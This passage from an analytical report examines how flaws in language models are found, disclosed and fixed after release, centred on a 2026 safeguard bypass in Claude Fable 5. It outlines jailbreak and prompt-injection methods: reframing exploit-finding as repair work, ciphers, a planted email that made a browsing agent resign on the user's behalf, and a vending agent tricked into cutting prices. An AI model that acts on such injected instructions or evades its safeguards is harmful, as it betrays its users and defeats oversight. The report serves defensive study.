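Even a change that seems harmless can cause problems for a business that uses the model. For example, an insurer might use a language model to sort letters from customers. The model replies with one word, such as "theft" or "injury", and another program sends the letter to the right department. After an update, the model might start adding a polite sentence, which the other program can't process. Or it might become more cautious about violence and refuse to sort letters that describe assaults. The developer's tests might show an improvement in both cases.

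The insurer can protect itself by testing each new version, which takes more work than it may seem. Suppose the old version sorts 2% of letters wrongly and the insurer wants to know if the new one gets 3% wrong. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, the standard formula for the number of letters to run through each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

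With $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.03$, this gives about 3,800 letters per version. At one minute per answer, checking both versions by hand would take about 127 hours. If 1,000 businesses did the same, the checking would take 127,000 hours in total, possibly far longer than the developer took to make the update. These numbers are again only an illustration, and a business with a stock of correctly sorted letters could automate most of the checking. Automation would be harder for a business that asks for free-form advice instead of one-word labels.

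The developer can reduce $T$ by keeping the old version available for a few months, but everyone who stays on that version remains exposed to the flaw. This increases $t$, and therefore $H$.

Flaws are also harder to track once customers have trained the model further. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a security team can normally tell from a program's version number whether it has a known flaw. But two customised models with the same origin may behave differently, so a flaw in one may be absent from the other. Each owner has to test for it separately, and the developer's fix may not suit every copy.

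### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of a model with open weights can't impose a fix. Each download puts a working copy on somebody else's computer, where it runs without any connection to the developer. The developer can remove the original file, warn users and publish a better version, but it can't delete the existing copies or make anyone replace them, and their owners can pass them on. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't help, because requests to these copies never reach those servers.

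Old software creates a similar problem. The 2017 WannaCry attack hit the UK's National Health Service especially hard because the service still relied on Windows XP, which, according to Lohn and Hoffman, had no patch available. A patch would at least have helped in that case, since the hospitals wanted to be safe.

Suppose people have downloaded 100,000 copies of a flawed model, and users replace half of the remaining copies every six months. After two years, 6,250 are still in use. This may be tolerable if the flaw endangers the users, as a weakness to prompt injection does, because careful users will be among the first to upgrade. If the flaw helps people misuse the model, those people have no reason to upgrade. They could keep the old copy indefinitely or train a newer one to stop refusing harmful requests.

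The same independence helps honest users. A business with its own copy isn't affected by sudden updates or withdrawals, so $T$ and $W$ can be close to zero, and it can add its own filters. But it also takes on much of the work of finding and fixing flaws, which the developer would do if it hosted the model.

### Flaws that appear only in use

Some of these costs are unavoidable. According to the NIST report, even after extensive testing, developers don't really know how a program will perform until people use it in real conditions. Boehm and Basili estimate that software projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework. They accept that other rework is unavoidable, because people often discover what they need from a system only by using it. People use language models for an even wider range of purposes, and suppliers can change the tools connected to a model after its release.

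Longer testing delays the benefits to users, and each additional month is likely to find fewer flaws than the one before. The sensible aim is to minimise the combined cost of testing before release and repairs afterwards, rather than to find every flaw early.

Boehm and Basili's figures show how close that balance can be for ordinary software. Highly dependable software costs about 50% more to develop. Maintenance then costs 15% less per instruction than development, while for undependable software it costs 50% more. If development accounts for 30% of the work and maintenance for 70%, and developing undependable software costs 1 unit, the two totals are

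$$\text{undependable: } 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.35$$

$$\text{dependable: } 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times (0.85 \times 1.5) \approx 1.34$$

Dependable and undependable software cost the developer about the same. The difference comes from lost sales, wasted working time, lawsuits and other damage in use. Boehm and Basili estimate that, for a typical commercial billing system, undependable software is about three times as expensive to own once these losses are included. Their figures come from models of conventional software projects. To make the same calculation, a developer of language models would need its own data on harm, false positives and customers' retesting.

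## What happened when a bypass was reported in Claude Fable 5 after launch?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, and every customer lost access to it for 19 days. The case involved most of the costs listed in the previous section, but nobody has published the amounts. People still disagree about how serious the bypass was.

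### Release and early testing

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders access to Anthropic's strongest models so they can find flaws in important software. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards, because the underlying model was very good at hacking. In tests reported in Anthropic's system card, it scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model, on skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

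The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user was notified. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers in a bug bounty, which pays people for flaws they find, and found no universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plainly worded and combined with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

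The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got further. SC Media reports that within a few hours it had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended this to harmful multi-step actions using tools, though it never completed a long attack. AISI called the results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the hours spent, because much of that time went to adapting its methods to long agent tasks. Anthropic still released the model, and mentioned AISI's progress in the launch announcement.

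### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report by its researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dealt with the White House himself and that President Trump approved the response.

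Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the ban also covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

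Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. The US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### What the bypass yielded

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, gave the most detailed public account. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

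The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote fixes when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The fixes also showed where the flaws were, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

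Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named for the exploit test, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

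This is good evidence that the bypass, as Amazon used it, gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same approach could have done with harder code. A test that contains only flaws ordinary models can find can't measure what else a stronger model can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

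### A margin for error

Anthropic had expected some bypasses of this kind and had built what it calls a safety margin into the classifiers. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a disguised harmful request would still look suspicious enough to be stopped.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the developer most wants to stop requests that score 0.7 or more. It could block at 0.7, but instead it sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.4. A request with an undisguised score of $h$ then gets through only if the disguise lowers its score by more than

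$$h - \tau$$

A rewording that lowers scores by 0.2 moves a borderline request from 0.5 to 0.3, which is below the threshold, but the classifier still blocks a clearly harmful request that drops from 0.8 to 0.6. However, the margin also means that honest users whose requests score between 0.4 and 0.7 don't get the stronger model's answer, and it doesn't help against a cipher the classifier can't read. These scores are invented to illustrate the principle Anthropic describes.

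Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", meaning professional attack work such as exploit development. They should allow benign work such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", falls between these and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would mostly like to allow this group but blocks a large share of it as part of the margin.

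Anthropic placed the Amazon bypass inside the margin and called the results routine defensive work. That description fits the fixes better than the exploit demonstration, since Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Defensive work and exploit development are hard to separate here because the best test of a fix is often to try the attack and see if it still works.

### The argument over severity

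The government's concern is easier to understand given how capable the model behind the classifiers was. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the standard Mythos had set. When a model is that capable, even a bypass with modest results is a warning, because nobody knows at first how much more the bypass will allow. AISI's results gave this view some support. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated and could have avoided the episode by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

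Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, according to CNAS, yet that model was still available in June. However, officials were proposing to apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above. Anthropic also said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

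About 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the suspension took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers could still use other tools. Moussouris also signed, but her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was.

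Moussouris, who knew the report, argued that the researchers had only asked the model for help that defenders need every day, and that removing its ability to give that help would make it worse at repairing software.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on June 26.

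So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that the technique could not be blocked, but right that blocking it would hurt legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Nobody outside the company can therefore compare the harm from those extra false positives with the damage the classifier prevents, as in the earlier illustration with 250,000 false positives a day.

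The benefit is also smaller than the 99% figure suggests. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the flaws in the Amazon report, so an attacker looking for those flaws might have lost very little. The classifier is more useful if it also stops people from using the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, but Anthropic published no result for that. The 99% figure also doesn't cover new variants of the technique.

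Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. When a model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help test them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes and provide computing power for joint research. It also opened a channel for outside researchers to report bypasses.

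### Scoring the bypass

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published the draft scale mentioned earlier, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

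An assessor scores the jailbreak on each of the scale's four criteria and adds up the scores. The table illustrates this with the Amazon bypass. Anthropic did not publish this assessment.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The technique gives attackers much more than existing tools do | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
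| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill | Middling, since the request was simple but the test scripts took manual work |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique | Full score, since it is now public |

A bypass that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria, so on Anthropic's evidence this one is CJS-0. But an assessor who thought the technique might also reveal flaws that other models miss would give it at least one point for capability gain. The other three scores would then count, and the rating could be considerably higher. In the scale's terms, the government and Anthropic disagreed about capability gain. Somebody still has to measure that gain, and a developer scoring its own model has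 an interest in a low result.

The total is a minimum, and assessors can raise it for special reasons, such as the lack of a quick repair. Moussouris's claim that the bypass couldn't meaningfully be fixed would qualify, although she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists other examples, including a public prompt, rated CJS-4, that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack.

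Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible for a single incident, since blocking one model achieves little if ten others can do the same thing. It is awkward for the industry as a whole, though, because if several developers release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds nothing to what the others already offer and so scores zero.

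CNAS proposed four criteria, three of which overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Depth would have been a useful way to describe the progress of AISI, which got several steps into an attack but did not complete it.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's, so the system looks like a later version of the July draft, or at least closely related to it. It is modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for rating flaws in ordinary software.

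### What the flaw cost and what the response cost

The flaw itself seems to have done little or no harm. Fable 5 was public for about three days before the suspension, and neither the government nor Anthropic has reported an attack that used the bypass. The researchers spent time finding it, and Anthropic spent time investigating it and training the classifier. Users now get more false alarms, but this may be partly due to the government's shutdown of the model, since Anthropic considered the bypass minor and might not have tightened the classifier otherwise.

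The withdrawal resulted entirely from the official response. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but those using Fable 5 for work that Opus couldn't do had to wait. Subscribers were supposed to get Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22, but they had it for only three days in June and another week in July, when it could make up no more than half of their weekly usage. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, which is extra work even for firms uninvolved in the bypass.

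Other consequences are more speculative. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. It also found it strange that the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and so stood to lose from the shutdown.

Neither Anthropic nor its customers have published a measured loss. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic names the June restrictions as a risk and warns that similar action could damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning about "material revenue losses", but that warning refers to an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

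Anthropic's third-quarter revenue doesn't show how much business it lost during the suspension, which fell almost entirely in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to causes other than the suspension, including stronger competition and customers' objections to Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to help detect new jailbreaks, and had said in June that this policy had "real costs" with customers. The safeguards may therefore have cost Anthropic more business than the suspension did.

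FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion after the suspension, but cut its estimated chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026. The forecasts don't account for any losses to Anthropic's customers.

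### Would earlier discovery have helped?

Finding the bypass before June 9 would have avoided little of the work and disruption the flaw caused. Anthropic would still have had to train much the same classifier, and it would have blocked the same harmless coding requests from the first day. The main benefit would have been avoiding three days of exposure, during which nobody is known to have been harmed.

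Anthropic could probably have avoided the suspension by blocking the technique before Amazon's researchers found it. But even if its own testers had found the technique first, they might well have classed it as minor and acceptable. Anthropic's policy was to accept narrow bypasses and concentrate on universal ones, and it had already released the model knowing that AISI had made a jailbreak for single questions.

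Telling the government early didn't produce agreement either. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company. US government testers had also helped attack the safeguards beforehand. Agreeing before launch on a threshold for withdrawing a model would probably have done more to prevent the shutdown than finding one more bypass. Kahn reported that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. If Amazon did so long before calling the White House, Anthropic may have had time to fix the problem quietly even after release.

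## How are flaws reported and fixed after release, and do the fixes hold?

Amazon could take its finding about Claude Fable 5 directly to the White House, but an academic, customer or hobbyist who finds a flaw in a language model first has to work out who will accept a report. Often, nobody accepts reports of jailbreaks.

For decades, the custom for reporting flaws in ordinary software has been coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it a few months to repair the flaw, and may then publish. Nasr and colleagues followed this custom, giving OpenAI 90 days before they described how ChatGPT could leak its training data. If a flaw affects several companies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all and arrange a common publication date, as it has done since 1988.

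### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reviewed the channels for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction, but only to people they have accepted and who have signed a secrecy agreement.

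Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out one company's terms for reporting jailbreaks. Participants get a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the live classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to those questions, and sets each reward using an internal rubric. Participants may say they belong to the programme, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

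Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it. After that, secrecy is harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also point out that the agreements leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may warn another whose model has the same weakness. For technical flaws in Anthropic's systems, however, the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to every affected organisation.

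Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel after the shutdown of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets the model to help with cyberattacks, and they don't have to sign a secrecy agreement. Finders may tell other developers, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why cyber jailbreaks got an open channel and biological ones didn't. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* now offers a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, so their claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction is too strong for Anthropic.

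Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme unsuitable for such problems because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting features inside its products, which the two tested. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. A second form covers illegal content and warns that Google may take no action. Neither lets the user describe the method behind a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also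 dispute that repairs have to take long, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Both sides could be right about repairs, since blocking a known class of attack is easier than removing the weakness behind it. But a slow repair is a poor reason not to accept detailed reports, because a developer that learns of a jailbreak today can search its traffic for the attack and close the accounts that use it, even if a lasting repair takes a year.

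Finders also face legal uncertainty, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, and the protection that companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers face legal risk too, because a record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may be why developers leave some reports unanswered, but they have no direct evidence that any developer ignored a report for this reason.

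### Sending one report to many developers

Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models from several companies, and a finder who wanted to warn all of them would have had to contact each one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

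Their own system, FLARE-AI, produces one report for many recipients. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even sending evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the finder fills in at least six fields and chooses from a list of developers, security bodies and databases. The software then writes the report in a standard format that the recipients' computers can process. By default it stores nothing centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves seeking unfixed flaws.

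CERT/CC is one of the recipients of reports from FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where appropriate. They can also assign entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration version that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI should cut most of that time, but nobody has measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make developers act on the reports they receive.

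Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade its severity by a common standard, and tell all the affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the finder could publish it, and they would jointly fund the finder's reward. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model and how long the fixes took.

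Those figures would let outsiders compare how quickly developers respond, which they currently can't do. A common grade would also make developers less tempted to play down flaws in their own models. To make reports easier to grade, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, which would help distinguish a technique that works reliably from one that worked once by chance. But the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so a leak would be unusually damaging. The clearing house would also need developers to cooperate, and most don't accept jailbreak reports now.

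### Four kinds of fix

The bookshop's assistant must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. Suppose someone reports that a customer got an ending by writing the request in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table lists the possible fixes from fastest to slowest.

| Fix | What it should stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
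| Block the known text | That exact message | The same message with one letter changed |
| Add a filter for a pattern | Most messages that look like shifted letters | The same request in Morse code |
| Retrain the safety classifier | Requests in this cipher, and perhaps in related codes | Disguises unlike its training examples |
| Retrain the model | Similar requests, in every product that uses the new version | New disguises, and any request to an old copy |

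Blocking a specific text can take minutes and hardly ever affects innocent customers. A pattern filter covers more texts, but it may also block a customer who sends a harmless puzzle in code. Neither method takes a message's meaning into account.

A classifier can learn something more general, such as the difference between a coded request for an ending and a coded request for opening hours. The developer needs many examples of both to train it, and then has to measure its false positives. The new classifier for Claude Fable 5 was ready within the 19-day suspension. Retraining the model itself usually takes longest because the change can affect unrelated answers and customers' products, but the model may learn to refuse the request without an outside filter.

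Flaws in the software around a model can be easier to fix completely than flaws in the model itself. If a browser extension checks that a person made each click, it can reject every click that another program forged, not just the ones in the bug report. A language model has no comparable way to check whether a request is honest.

### Blocking a class of attacks after one example

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google is based on evidence from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The team accepted that some jailbreaks would succeed and tested how well a developer could respond after noticing them. They used six kinds of attack, including ciphers, many-shot jailbreaking and conversations that build gradually to a harmful request. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each.

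A single example isn't much to train on, so the team had a language model describe the trick behind each example and apply it to other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack and used the results to build five defences, including pattern filters written by a language model and a retrained safety classifier. The defences protected GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

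The team tested the defences on new requests that used the same tricks, and on variants the defender had never seen. For the cipher attack, the defender saw the Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the variant used Morse code. With one example of each attack, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the same tricks and by 93.6% for the variants. The pattern filters reduced it more than fifteenfold for the same tricks, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did.

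Most of the classifier's advantage came from the generated examples. When the team trained it only on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both tests. With the full set of generated examples, this fell to about 1.3%.

The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as those in its training data, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a developer's real customers might see more false positives.

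A larger limitation is that nobody attacked the repaired system. The researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the request until one version worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much difference such adaptive attacks can make. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. Their results are good evidence that a developer can quickly stop copies and close variants of a known jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that a developer can stop a determined attacker.

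The method also can't start until somebody notices the jailbreak. Suppose that monitoring catches each success with probability $q$, independently of the others. Once it has caught one, the fix takes $t$ days, during which the attack succeeds $r$ times a day. The expected number of successes before the fix is

$$\frac{1}{q} + r t$$

With invented values of $q = 0.02$, $r = 40$ and $t = 3$, this comes to 170 successes, 50 of them before anyone notices. That may be tolerable if each success produces an insulting poem. But if a single answer could cause a disaster, a fast response comes too late, and Peng and colleagues say that relying on it alone may be inadequate in such cases.

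### Repaired Go programs

Researchers have tested repeated repairs most thoroughly on programs that play Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. Computers play it far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not the network's parameters.

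The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Researchers repeated the attack on the repaired version of KataGo, a Go program, and found a different weakness. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the stones. The attack won 95.7% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than any human. The opponent played poorly enough that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned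 the trick from its games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against a version that used 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the repaired program. The retrained opponent used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

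*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more ambitious repairs. The first was a later version of KataGo with more than twice as much training against the ring attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's usual design had trouble recognizing a large ring as a whole. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

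| Repair | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on the ring attack (December 2023 version) | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with further positions added (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
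| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers most of the time. Its training didn't carry over to slightly different rings, which people could hardly tell from the earlier ones and found no harder to defend against. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 steps to Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never played against it before, so the usual network design can't be the only cause of the weakness.

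The repairs still increased the computing power needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues' passing trick took about 20 days of training on one graphics processor. The ring attack took about 2,223 such days, and adapting it to the retrained KataGo took another 1,155 and produced a much lower win rate. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the ring attacker also trained against versions that searched ahead. Tseng and colleagues' separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, and more training had stopped helping. Its training had used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked.

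Blocking any one attack took comparatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it on a large enough collection of attacks, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computing power.

Language models are probably harder to repair than Go programs. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, and a program that defends itself better doesn't become less useful. A chatbot can resist attacks by refusing more requests, but this makes it less useful. However, the attackers in these studies could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, whereas a developer that hosts its own language model can close accounts and update the model while somebody is still looking for a weakness.

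### OpenAI's continuing cycle

OpenAI now treats fixing flaws in the browsing agent of ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, as a permanent process. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it uses a language model trained by reinforcement learning to search for prompt injections that work on the agent. The attacking model tries each idea in a simulator, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI has a chance to find attacks first.

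In one example, the attacking model wrote an email instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

When the search finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It can also imitate attacks that outsiders have used and feed them into the same process. OpenAI had already released a newly trained version to all Atlas users by the time of the announcement. It gave no success rates from before and after this update, so the example shows that the process can find and ship a fix, but not how well the fix worked. OpenAI expects to continue this work for years and considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

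OpenAI published some figures in July 2026, when it introduced GPT-Red, the more powerful attacker described earlier. The company had used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every main model since GPT-5.3. One early version had discovered a type of attack that uses text imitating the target model's private reasoning. These attacks fooled GPT-5.1 in more than 95% of attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol in less than 10%. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier, and the company's tests showed no loss of ordinary abilities.

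This is real progress, and the fixes did more than block a list of known texts. But the attacks still sometimes worked several models after they were discovered, and OpenAI kept finding new kinds of attack as it trained stronger attackers.

GPT-Red also found flaws in a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published the results. Outside attackers who could build or buy a similar copy could prepare in the same way.

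### Vassilev's proof

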